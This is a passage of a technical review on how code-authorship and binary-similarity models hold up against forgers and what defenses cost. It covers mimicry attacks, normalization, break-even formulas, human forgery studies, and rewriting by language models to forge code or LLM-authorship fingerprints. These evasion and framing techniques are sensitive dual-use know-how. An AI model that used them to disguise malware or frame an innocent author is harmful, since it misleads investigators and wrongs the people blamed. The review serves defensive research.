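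Two of the reported figures also need correcting because the text and table don't match. In the text, retraining increases how often HermesSim ranks the original in its top ten by 52 percentage points, but in the table the increase is 61 points, so the final rate is either 67% or 76%. The text also puts the share of imitations that still succeed against HermesSim at about 25%, but the table implies 10%. The 25% matches the pair-by-pair rate from before retraining.

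The AUC problem is more serious. The study reports changes of −0.08 for GMN, −0.28 for HermesSim and −0.56 for Zeek, labeled as changes from the values under attack. Zeek's AUC under attack was 0.10, so retraining would have lowered it to −0.46, which is impossible. The changes are most likely relative to the values before the attack, which would make the AUCs after retraining 0.92, 0.72 and 0.29.

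It is unclear whether those three numbers describe ordinary or disguised code. If they describe ordinary code, retraining badly damaged HermesSim and made Zeek almost useless, which is close to the study's own account that Zeek collapses to nearly random output. If they describe disguised code, all three models improved, from 0.39, 0.42 and 0.10. The second reading fits the search results better, since a model that ranks the target in its top ten 56% of the time and the original 14% of the time should have an AUC well below 0.5. On that reading, Zeek performed very poorly before retraining and slightly less poorly afterwards, rather than collapsing, and the study doesn't measure how retraining affected performance on ordinary code.

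### Defenses that nobody has tried on Kelpie

Kelpie's developers suggest other defenses without testing them, including normalizing or deobfuscating the code before the model processes it, which they warn is resource-intensive. Removing computations whose results are never used looks feasible, since compilers do it routinely. Removing branches that never run is as hard as it is for bogus control flow. FastNorm's losses to an adaptive attacker are also a reason to test any binary normalizer against an attacker who has a copy of it. A normalizer that simplifies too much could also erase the small differences between a flawed function and its patched version.

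Another suggestion is to use stronger evidence of what code does, such as data flow or execution. The existing results are only mildly encouraging. HermesSim, which uses data flow, was the most resistant model, but a quarter of the imitations still succeeded against it. Trex, which learned from execution traces, did worse than average in searches. But Capozzi and colleagues point out that Trex uses traces only in pretraining and compares functions by their static code, so it isn't a good test of execution evidence.

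A system that ran both functions on the same inputs and compared the results should be much harder to fool, because code that never runs would not affect the results. It would also be slow and would need inputs that reach the interesting parts of the function. The functions in Kelpie's main test make no system calls, which programs use to read files or access the network. Malware has to make such calls to do harm, so comparing execution results might work better on real malware than on this dataset.

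Uhm and colleagues also recommend training on known transformations and combining static with dynamic features. They tested neither, and the retraining experiment gives some reason to doubt the first.

Chen and colleagues decide where to change a function by using an explainer, a tool that estimates which parts of an input influenced a model's answer. Their attack did slightly better than that of Capozzi and colleagues in most tests. For jTrans, at least one version of the target was among the top five of 128 candidates 91% of the time, compared with 82% for the older method and 49% before any attack.

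They suggest defenses such as making the model's behavior harder to explain and detecting suspicious series of queries. Neither would affect Kelpie, which does not query the model. They also mention randomized smoothing, a form of voting like EnBecome's, which protects best when the attacker has changed only a small part of the input. Kelpie reshapes the whole function, so most of the copies used in the vote would still contain forged evidence.

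The Kelpie paper's most interesting proposal is to look for inconsistencies between a function's structure and its behavior. Such a detector would only have to flag that something is wrong, not identify the original. Existing models already provide part of the signal. In the pair-by-pair test, 41% of the attacks on HermesSim and 50% of those on Trex ended in confusion, meaning the model accepted both the original and the target as matches. If those two functions do unrelated things, the double match is itself suspicious, and a system could send it to a human with almost no extra effort.

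False alarms would be the main difficulty. Companies obfuscate legitimate software to protect it, so it also contains branches that never run and structure that does not fit its behavior. Matching both the original and the target is not a sign of mimicry when the target is a patched version of the original, because the two are nearly identical and an unaltered copy of either should match both.

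## What robustness costs in accuracy

Kelpie's developers did not report how retraining affected their models' accuracy on ordinary code, so readers cannot judge whether retraining was worthwhile. Such figures exist for the authorship defenses, where normalization lowered the recurrent network's accuracy on ordinary code by 9.7 points. That loss outweighs the protection unless attackers have rewritten at least 12% of the files the model receives, or about 17% if they know about the normalizer.

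### The break-even share

Suppose attackers have rewritten a share q of the files that a model receives. If c is the clean accuracy and r the robust accuracy, the model labels a share (1 − q) × c + q × r of all files correctly. A defense that lowers c by L points and raises r by G points changes that total by

q × G − (1 − q) × L,

which is positive only when q is larger than

L / (L + G).

If attackers have rewritten 100 of 1,000 files with the full search, the undefended network labels about 796 files correctly and the normalized one about 780, so the defense lowers accuracy. If they have rewritten 200, the undefended network labels about 709 correctly and the normalized one about 773, so the defense raises it. Wang and colleagues say the trade is worthwhile when a sizable portion of the inputs comes from attackers, and the formula gives the minimum portion.

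All rows in the table use the Code Jam C++ files. L and G are in percentage points.

| Defense and model | Attack | L | G | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization, recurrent network | full search | 9.7 | 70.6 | 12% |
| Normalization, recurrent network | adaptive | 9.7 | 49.0 | 16.5% |
| Normalization, random forest | full search | 14.3 | 69.4 | 17% |
| Normalization, random forest | adaptive | 14.3 | 36.5 | 28% |
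| Adversarial training, recurrent network | full search | 11.7 | 24.2 | 33% |
| RoPGen, PbNN | hiding by style copying | 17.2 | about 40 | about 30% |
| RoPGen, PbNN | hiding by search, three rewrites | 17.2 | about 11 | about 61% |
| RoPGen, DL-CAIS | hiding by style copying | −3.9 | about 74 | none |

For the adaptive rows, G is the difference between the normalized model under the adaptive attack and the undefended model under the full search, because an attacker uses whatever works best on each model. Wang and colleagues also ran the adaptive attack on the undefended models. These did better against it than against the full search (21.1% for the network and 10.2% for the forest) because the adaptive attack leaves out most of the rewrites. Using those figures would raise the thresholds to 25% and 35%.

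The RoPGen rows are approximations. Li and colleagues report attack success rates, so G comes from the earlier formula for robust accuracy, and it combines clean accuracy for all 204 authors with attack results for only 20 of them. An attacker who chose the better attack on each PbNN model would use style copying on the undefended model and the search on the defended one, which gives a threshold of about 43%.

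The threshold also depends on the data. On the contest Java files, RoPGen lowered PbNN's accuracy by only 2.6 points, so the threshold against style copying is about 8%.

DL-CAIS has no break-even point because RoPGen raised or preserved its clean accuracy on all four datasets. The defense is worth using even if nobody attacks, and its only drawback is the extra computing time.

Better protection can lower these thresholds only so far. A model's robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy, so L + G is at most the undefended model's clean accuracy, and the break-even share is at least L divided by that accuracy. For the normalized network, this minimum is 9.7 / 88.4, or 11%. Even a perfect normalizer with the same clean accuracy would therefore reduce overall accuracy if attackers had rewritten fewer than one file in ten. To lower the threshold much further, researchers would have to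 reduce the loss on ordinary code.

### How much code is forged

*Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* reports two real rates of forged commits. In the PHP queue, 2 of 26,680 commits were forged, or 0.0075%. The rate was about 1% (62 of 5,906) in 40 Python projects, which the researchers chose because the ForceMemo attacker had hit them. In one artificial test they attributed 10% of commits to the wrong author, and even that rate is below every threshold in the table. Neither real attacker imitated anyone's style, so the share of disguised commits was lower still.

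In routine screening, then, a defense that lowers clean accuracy will make a model wrong more often overall. In a criminal investigation, by contrast, the investigator has a few files, and their author has a strong motive to hide. Here q is the investigator's estimate of the chance that someone disguised the file, and none of these researchers measured how often malware authors do so. An estimate of one in three would justify normalizing for the recurrent network and probably for the forest, but it would not justify using RoPGen for PbNN if the attacker can choose between the two attacks.

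### False accusations and missed forgeries

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake on a rewritten file is k times as bad as one on an ordinary file, the threshold becomes L / (L + k × G). For the normalized network against an adaptive attacker, k = 10 lowers it from 16.5% to about 2%. The defense is justified at the ForceMemo rate if k is at least about 19, and at the PHP rate if k is at least about 2,600. A k of 2,600 is not absurd for a backdoor in software that runs a large part of the web, if a mistake on an ordinary commit takes only a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

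Often, though, mistakes on ordinary files do more harm than missed forgeries. These models always name an author, so a wrong label on an ordinary file points to an innocent person. The undefended network mislabels 116 of 1,000 ordinary files, and the normalized one mislabels 213. For a teacher who considers a false accusation five times as bad as a missed forgery, k = 0.2 and the threshold rises to 50%.

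An analyst can avoid some false accusations by giving no answer when the model is unsure. In *Git Blame Who?*, Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2017) sort a random forest's answers by the share of trees that voted for the chosen author and measure the accuracy at each level. An analyst can use the resulting calibration curve to choose a cut-off, though this also discards some correct answers. The method works only if the model is right when it is confident. Yemets and Horváth report that the most confident answers on contest code were nearly all correct, but that no cut-off gave useful accuracy on assignments with a single expected solution. The studies of normalization and RoPGen include no such curve for attacked files, and a successful imitation could make a model confident about the wrong person.

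Screening for rare forgeries produces mostly false alarms, even with a good model. At a threshold that flagged 1% of genuine commits, Ravich and Fire's best detector caught 77% of the commits they had attributed to the wrong author. In a queue the size of PHP's, that threshold would flag about 267 genuine commits to find at most two forgeries. That many false alarms is acceptable if a flag leads someone to read the commit, but not if it amounts to an accusation.

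### Why the defenses cannot simply be ranked

The defenses' thresholds are not directly comparable, because some rows come from tests with stronger attackers than others. Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both ran the 2019 search against nearly identical versions of DL-CAIS on the same 1,632 files. The undefended model kept 0.9% accuracy in Wang and colleagues' study but about 11% in Li and colleagues' study, because the latter allowed at most three rewrites per program.

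Other studies differ even more in what they measure. Dipongkor and colleagues applied one rewrite at a time to LeetCode solutions and counted only the solutions that the model had labelled correctly. Li and colleagues divided the number of successful imitations by the total number of test programs. Choi and colleagues asked whether two files had the same author, which a random guess gets right half the time.

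Normalization probably holds up better than RoPGen against the search. The normalized network kept 49.9% accuracy against a search that took the normalizer into account and wasn't limited to three rewrites, while DL-CAIS with RoPGen kept about 38% against only three rewrites. But RoPGen's clean accuracy is 13.4 points higher, and nobody has tested FastNorm, which leaves names unchanged, against style copying, which usually changes them.

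### From contest code to real repositories

All the thresholds in the table come from contest files, and models recognise authors much less well in ordinary projects. Bogomolov and colleagues attribute this partly to "work context", meaning the part of the codebase, the subject, the naming conventions and the tools that surround a programmer. They took newly written methods from IntelliJ IDEA, a large Java project, and split them between training and testing in nine ways. PbNN was right 48% of the time when an author's training and test methods could come from neighbouring folders, but 22% of the time when they had to come from entirely different parts of the project.

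This is a cleaner measurement than the drop from 98% to 22% mentioned earlier, which also reflects a switch from whole files to single methods. Accuracy was also less than a third as high when the training and test code came from the most distant periods as when they came from neighbouring ones, though the project had changed as well as its programmers.

Work context also complicates Li and colleagues' GitHub results. Their Java files come from 40 projects, each written by a single developer, so a model can identify the author by recognising the project's subject, which doesn't change when the style is rewritten. After RoPGen training, style copying hid the author of only 4.2% of those files from DL-CAIS, but some of that robustness may come from recognising the project.

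Dauber and colleagues used Git's record of who last changed each line to split shared C++ files from GitHub into pieces by one person. More than half of the pieces in their smaller dataset were a single line. With 106 programmers, the random forest attributed about 73% of pieces to the right author. Averaging its probabilities over at least 15 pieces from the same unknown account raised this to 99%. This is a serious threat to anonymous contributors, but averaging does little against impersonation. An intruder in a stolen account may add just one commit, and combining it with the owner's genuine work would hide it.

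Newer measurements show how much accuracy depends on the data. Yemets and Horváth trained a small neural network on contest code and student code. With 100 authors in each set, it correctly attributed 94.8% of contest files and 17.6% of student files. With 500 authors in each, it correctly attributed 89.2% and 7.7%. Accuracy also varied between sets of contest code. Their CodeBERT model reached 70.7% on the 1,000 most active contestants but 11.3% on 1,000 contestants with ten solutions each, although the two sets came from different archives.

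*Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* found a similar gap, with mean accuracy of 93.8% on contest code and 9.4% on student repositories. Adding the history of the work, such as the timing and size of commits, raised accuracy on the student repositories to 23.3%. An imitator could forge some of that history too. The ForceMemo attacker kept the original author dates of the commits they overwrote.

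Accuracy can also be high simply because there are few possible authors. On LeetCode, Dipongkor and colleagues report 94% accuracy for C# and 64% for C++, and they attribute the gap to the greater similarity of the C++ solutions. But only four of the 198 authors wrote any C#, compared with 142 who wrote C++, so the language alone narrows a C# sample to four candidates.

Nobody has measured L and G under these harder conditions. If normalization still lowered clean accuracy by 9.7 points when it was only 22% to begin with, the break-even share would be at least 44%. If the loss shrank in proportion to accuracy, the break-even share would still be at least 11%.

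### What a fair test needs

Wang and colleagues come closest to a fair test, since they measure accuracy with and without attack in the same units and let the attacker know the defense. But they used one contest dataset and did not measure imitation. A fair comparison of defenses would have to meet these conditions:

- Every defense uses the same files, the same authors and the same base models, and the researchers train the undefended models as carefully as the defended ones.
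- Each author's training and test code comes from different tasks, different parts of a project or different projects, and the training code is older.
- The attacker knows the defense and can choose among search, style copying and rewriting by a current language model. Some of the rewrites are ones that the defense has never seen.
- The researchers report results for several limits on rewrites and queries, including none, and run tests to check that the rewritten programs still work.
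- They report clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the imitation rate over the same set of files, so that anyone can work out the break-even share.
- Some test files come from people outside the candidate list, and the model may decline to answer. The researchers then count how often it names an innocent person.
- They state how they chose the authors, how many files each one has, how long the files are and how much code the authors share. Yemets and Horváth ask for most of these details because two datasets with equally many authors can differ greatly in difficulty.

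## Whether style can identify an author who knows the defense

None of the studies described so far meets all of those conditions, so the evidence on determined imitators comes from theory and a few smaller experiments. In most of it, whichever side adapts last has the advantage. In one experiment, rewriting programs in other people's styles cut a model's accuracy from 75.4% to 5.0%. After retraining on such rewrites, the model reached 56.3% on a test set that mixed altered and original files.

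### One right answer in 204

Normalization is based on a graph that links two programs when the attacker can rewrite one as the other. A robust model gives the same label to every program in a connected component of this graph. If the attacker can use every rewrite that preserves a program's behaviour, each component contains all the programs that behave the same way.

If 204 authors solve one contest task with equivalent programs, all 204 files are in one component, so the model assigns them to the same author and labels one file correctly, or 0.49%. With eight tasks, it can label eight of 1,632 files correctly, the same share. Naming the same author for every file would be just as accurate. Coding style consists of differences between programs that do the same job, so a model that ignores all those differences cannot use style to identify authors.

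Other kinds of model do no better against this attacker. Every rewrite is reversible because equivalence works in both directions. Wang and colleagues proved that when rewrites are reversible, no model has a higher robust accuracy than the best normalized one. The attacker could replace Alice's program with the one Bob wrote.

But real contest solutions are rarely equivalent on every input. In an example from Quiring and colleagues, two authors' programs solve the same task, but one prints its answers to seven decimal places and the other to ten. Other solutions may agree on the contest's inputs but differ on larger numbers. Under strict equivalence, many components would contain only one author's file, and a fully invariant model could in principle label those files correctly.

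But a forger has no reason to be that strict. An intruder needs a backdoor to work and doesn't care how many decimals the program prints. If the forger may change anything that doesn't affect the goal, the 204 solutions form one component again.

Models stay above this limit in practice because attackers can make only some of the possible rewrites. The 2019 attack, for example, cannot switch a program to a different algorithm. Wang and colleagues' normalized models stayed far above 0.49% even when the attacker knew the normalizer. The margin above the limit should shrink as rewriting tools improve.

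### Why no tool can anonymize every program

The limit above favours people who want to hide, but a result from Horlboge and colleagues seems to favour the analyst. They call a program k-anonymous for a given attribution method if the method gives the true author exactly the same confidence as at least k − 1 other people, and universally k-anonymous if this holds for every possible method. They proved that no algorithm can turn every program into a universally k-anonymous one with the same behaviour.

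The proof uses the known result that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two always behave alike. Suppose an anonymizing tool Y existed and was run on a program by Alice and a program by Bob.

If the two programs behave alike, Y must turn them into exactly the same text. Otherwise the outputs would differ somewhere. Call a piece of text that appears in Alice's output but not in Bob's δ. Then this method tells the two apart with complete confidence:

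A_δ(p) = (1, 0) if p contains δ, and (0, 1) otherwise.

The first number is the confidence in Alice, and the second is the confidence in Bob. A_δ identifies both authors, so the outputs were not anonymous. Y preserves behaviour, so if the two programs behave differently, Y must turn them into different texts.

Anyone could therefore check whether two programs are equivalent by running both through Y and comparing the results. No algorithm can do that for every pair, so Y cannot exist.

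A tool might rewrite the two list-summing functions from the start of this report to have the same names, layout and loop, but leave Bob's conditional operator where Alice has an `if`. A rule that attributes a file to Alice if it contains `if`, and to Bob otherwise, would then identify both authors.

Whoever writes this rule needs both outputs and must already know which one is Alice's. An investigator has only some older programs by Alice and one unsigned file. A fragment that separates this pair may not appear in her next program. The theorem shows that a successful method exists for any tool that leaves a difference, but not how to find that method without already knowing which output is Alice's.

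The definition is also extremely strict. It covers even a method that ignores the file and always gives Alice 60% and Bob 40%, and no program can be anonymous under that method. A tool might still protect programs in a restricted language, or against the methods analysts actually use. The theorem also concerns ties between suspects, whereas an imitator only needs the model to score the wrong person highest, which is much easier. The theorem therefore does not protect victims of imitation.

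The two results don't conflict, because a different side moves last in each. In the first, the attacker picks any equivalent program after the model is fixed. In the second, the analyst picks a method to suit the tool's output after seeing it. An attacker who reads the `if` rule can defeat it by replacing the `if`. If another difference remains, the analyst can write another rule, and so on until the two texts are identical. No method can then separate them, and the 1-in-204 limit applies.

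Undecidability also limits defenders. A perfect normalizer would give two programs the same standard form exactly when they are equivalent. Comparing those forms would decide program equivalence, which is undecidable, so a perfect normalizer is impossible, as is a perfect anonymizer.

### Thirty programmers and four disguises

Horlboge and colleagues also tested how well disguises work in practice. They collected 240 C programs by 30 authors who had all solved the same eight Code Jam tasks, removed the comments, and standardized the layout. They trained on seven tasks and tested on the eighth. Clean accuracy was 68.8% for the random forest and 75.4% for DL-CAIS's recurrent network, compared with 3.3% for guessing.

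They then disguised the programs in four ways:

- Their own normalizer applied 13 rules, which among other things gave all variables and functions generic names.
- The 2019 search attack imitated other styles until the model named the wrong author.
- Stunnix, an obfuscation tool, scrambled names, constants and text strings but kept the program's structure.
- Tigress, a much stronger tool, merged functions, hid library calls, and replaced code with an interpreter for a custom instruction set.

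In the static test, the models trained only on ordinary code. In the adaptive test, the analyst knew about the disguise and retrained the models on disguised programs. The table gives the percentage of files each model attributed to their real authors.

| Disguise | Forest, static | Network, static | Forest, retrained | Network, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | 20.4 | 14.6 | 53.3 | 52.9 |
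| Style imitation | 11.7 | 5.0 | 68.8 | 56.3 |
| Stunnix | 37.1 | 39.2 | 62.5 | 50.4 |
| Tigress | 3.3 | 3.3 | 24.6 | 12.1 |

Retraining recovered less accuracy on imitated code than it appears to have. After retraining, the test set for normalization and imitation contained both the original and the disguised version of every file, whereas the static test used only disguised files. If the network was still right on 75.4% of the originals, it was right on only about 37% of the imitations. Even if it labelled every original correctly, it was right on about 13% of the imitations, well above guessing.

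The forest's accuracy of 68.8% and its spread across the eight tasks both match its results on unmodified code to three decimals. That is an odd coincidence, so the network's result is probably more reliable.

Obfuscated code is easy to recognise, so for the two obfuscation tools the analyst trained and tested only on obfuscated files. Before retraining, both models got exactly one file in 30 right on every task under Tigress, probably because they attributed every file to the same author. After retraining, the forest attributed 59 of the 240 files correctly and the network 29, compared with eight expected from guessing.

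Horlboge and colleagues looked for clues that survived obfuscation with Tigress. Tigress hides text strings by generating them at run time, but the length of the generating code reveals the length of the string. The obfuscated code calls library functions by their addresses, but it still specifies each function's type and sometimes its parameter names. For example, `abs` and `close` have the same type but can be told apart by their parameter names, `__x` and `filedes`.

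The researchers then removed these clues. They padded the strings, included every standard header, and added a call to every library function that appeared anywhere in the dataset. Accuracy fell to 7.1% for the forest and 5.8% for the network, even after another round of retraining. This required inspecting the models' decisions, which someone hiding from an unknown analyst normally can't do.

They also propose an uncertainty score for how well an author is hidden:

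u_k = 1 − (largest − smallest),

where the two values come from the k confidences closest to the true author's, including the true author's own. If the confidences are 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the first author's score with k = 3 is 0.3 and the second author's is 0.9. With 30 authors and k = 5, Horlboge and colleagues require a score of about 0.96. Tigress reached this before the analyst retrained, but afterwards it scored only 0.91 against the forest and 0.87 against the network.

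The score is hard to compare between models. On unmodified code, the forest's score was 0.84 although it identified the right author for most files, apparently because it spreads its confidence widely, while the network's was 0.26. The score also doesn't measure whether an innocent person is blamed. If a model gives Bob 0.7 and gives Alice, Carol and Dave 0.1 each, Alice's score with k = 3 is a perfect 1, even though the model attributes her program to Bob.

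### Who adapts last

In a criminal investigation, the suspect file no longer changes, so the investigator can spend years on it, try new models, and train on the output of every known disguising tool. Barkhordar and Thapa give a small example of how training helps, using programs written by language models. On normalized programs, models that judged authorship without any training did no better than guessing in ten of twelve re-tested cases, but a trained classifier could still separate most pairs.

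Stylometry works best when there are few suspects, plenty of code by each, and a disguise that the investigator can recognise and reproduce. A success rate of 24.6% against Tigress is more than seven times the rate expected from guessing, and it could narrow a list of suspects. It could not support an accusation, because about three out of four identifications would be wrong.

Having several files by the same unknown author might help identify that author, but perhaps not in every case. On disguised code, Horlboge and colleagues' network identified some authors almost every time and others almost never. More files by an author in the second group would mostly produce more wrong answers.

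The investigator also has to guess whether the code is disguised and, if so, how. The kind of disguise matters because, in RoPGen's results, training on one kind of rewriting gave little protection against another. In a real case, nobody can tell the investigator whether the answer was right.

With a deployed detector, such as a plagiarism checker or a tool that screens new commits, the operator trains the model first, and the attacker then rewrites code until it passes. This order favors the forger most, and the 2019 search showed how badly an undefended model can do in this situation.

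Horlboge and colleagues didn't let the imitator attack again after retraining. Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained network was right on only 25.1% of files under the full search, which suggests that another attack would have lowered accuracy. The datasets and the strength of the training attacks differ, so the gap between 56.3% and 25.1% is only a rough measure of how much the imitator gains by attacking last.

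Hiding the model's scores or limiting the number of queries offers limited protection. In the 2019 attack, 79% of the imitations that fooled a stand-in model also fooled the real random forest. For compiled code, Kelpie needed no queries.

The operator would do better to store all submissions and check them again whenever the model improves. This helps a university, which could still act on a plagiarised assignment a year later, much more than a project that discovers a backdoor after a year.

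### Forgers and analysts who work by hand

Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno (2018), in *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style*, asked 28 C and C++ programmers to imitate another programmer's style without any special tools. Each programmer studied two authors' solutions to the same problems, then changed one author's program to look like the other's work. The programmers knew nothing about the classifier, the random forest of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues.

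On the first attempt, 61.1% of the forgeries passed as the chosen author's work, and 73.3% at least hid the real author. The forgers could then test their code against the classifier and keep editing, which raised the figures to 70.0% and 80.0%. Imitation worked slightly better with 50 candidate authors (73.3%) than with five (66.6%). The forest had about 43 files on average for each of the five authors the forgers copied, far more than the seven or eight in most Code Jam experiments.

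The forgers made mostly shallow edits. They changed variable names, copied whole lines from the target's other programs, and included the libraries the target used, but almost none of them changed an algorithm. Even so, only 23.5% of the features in an average forgery kept their original values.

Simko and colleagues then asked 21 other programmers to act as analysts and judge whether a particular author had written each of 12 files. Four files were real, four were by other people, and four were forgeries. The forgeries fooled the analysts 56.6% of the time, while the analysts were right on 92.7% of the genuine files. The researchers then had them judge the same files again after warning them that some might be forged. The forgeries succeeded only 23.7% of the time, but accuracy on genuine files dropped to 76.2%.

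The warning therefore lowered accuracy by 16.5 points on genuine files and raised it by 32.9 points on forgeries. By the break-even formula from the previous section, it improves overall accuracy only if more than 33% of files are forged. In this test exactly a third were, so the analysts were right on about nine of the 12 files with or without the warning. In ordinary screening, where forgeries are rare, telling people to be suspicious would make them wrong more often.

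Some analysts found promising evidence where a forger had copied an author's habits but not the circumstances in which the author had them. One noticed that a file used underscores as variable names, which was typical of its supposed author. But that author did so only in very short functions that called a helper to do the work, and this file used them in a long loop. The file also included `assert.h` without using `assert`.

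Simko and colleagues recommend that classifiers use such features, as well as higher-level choices about how an author designs a program. The best argument that style can survive imitation is that a forger has to understand these habits before copying them. But the evidence is thin. When the analysts saw a real program and a forgery for the same problem side by side, they could not tell them apart, and picked the forgery as the real one 53.1% of the time. A forger who knew that the model checked for context could also study it.

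### When the victim's code is public

Open-source developers publish plenty of code that an imitator can study. *Adversarial Authorship Attribution in Open-Source Projects* (Matyukhina, Stakhanova and colleagues, 2019) is motivated by a scenario in which an exploit writer, Bob, collects Alice's code from GitHub and writes malware in her style so that the police will blame her.

The attack by Matyukhina and colleagues tries different rewrites of Bob's programs, in layout, wording, syntax and control flow, and keeps those that bring his features closest to Alice's, measured by cosine similarity. Bob needs to find the best rewrites only once per victim, and can then apply them to anything he writes. They tested the attack on four attribution systems and report that they could imitate 73.48% of the authors in a Code Jam dataset and 68.1% of those on GitHub.

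Names are especially useful to an imitator. In the 2019 search attack, having two sample files by the target author raised the success rate by 12.2 percentage points against the neural network, but by only 6.1 against the random forest. The network relies more on simple features such as declared names and included libraries, which are hard to guess without samples but easy to copy from them.

Keeping an author's samples secret would not prevent imitation, which still worked about 70% of the time without them. In that test, the attacker could query the model and use its scores to tell which guesses were good. Private samples of Alice's work help an analyst most when the forger can't query any model.

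Alice could protect herself by making her published code less distinctive. Matyukhina and colleagues also tried this, choosing rewrites that moved an author's programs as far as possible from the author's usual style while keeping them readable. On GitHub files, the random forest's accuracy fell from 80.92% to 27.96%, and to 0% when they also flattened the control flow. Bob would then have much less to copy, but an analyst would also have little of Alice's real style to compare with the malware, and so could not use style to clear her.

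### Rewriting by language models

Imitating an author's style by hand takes skill and patience. Language models could make it quick and easy, as they already have for ordinary text. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite one language model's summaries so that classifiers would attribute them to another. The small model succeeded 60.8% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the best published method, without ever querying the classifiers used to evaluate it.

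The researchers then added the open model Gemma to the classifiers as a fifth candidate, and the rewriter's success rate on news summaries fell from 70.2% to 41.4%. After they trained the rewriter further on summaries written by Gemma, it passed those off as a chosen commercial model's work 68.3% of the time. The two tests used different source models, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the attacker evidently adapted without much trouble.

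A rewritten program also has to work, which makes code harder to forge than a summary. Pordanesh and Tan had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 disguise ten Java files, and their classifier failed to recognise 24% of GPT-3.5's rewrites and 29% of GPT-4's. Of the 80 rewrites that they could compile and test, 46 worked, and only eight both worked and evaded the classifier. The study used only ten files and two old models, so it is weak evidence about what a current model could do. The classifier's task was also easier than recognising a personal style, because it identified the repository a file came from.

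More capable models would bring attackers closer to the 1-in-204 limit because they could rewrite a program with a different algorithm. Defenders can use the same models to produce training examples or to look for the kind of misplaced habit that Simko's analysts noticed. There is not yet a good test of either attack or defense with current models.

Honest use of AI may also weaken the evidence. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) examined 33,580 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from five coding agents. A classifier using 41 features identified the agent with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 97.2%. The clues included the length of commit messages, the way agents described their changes, and how many conditionals and comments the code contained.

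*Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* leaves open whether the person writing the prompts still influences the style of the final commit. If that influence is small, an intruder could match Alice's recent style by using the same agent, without studying her code.
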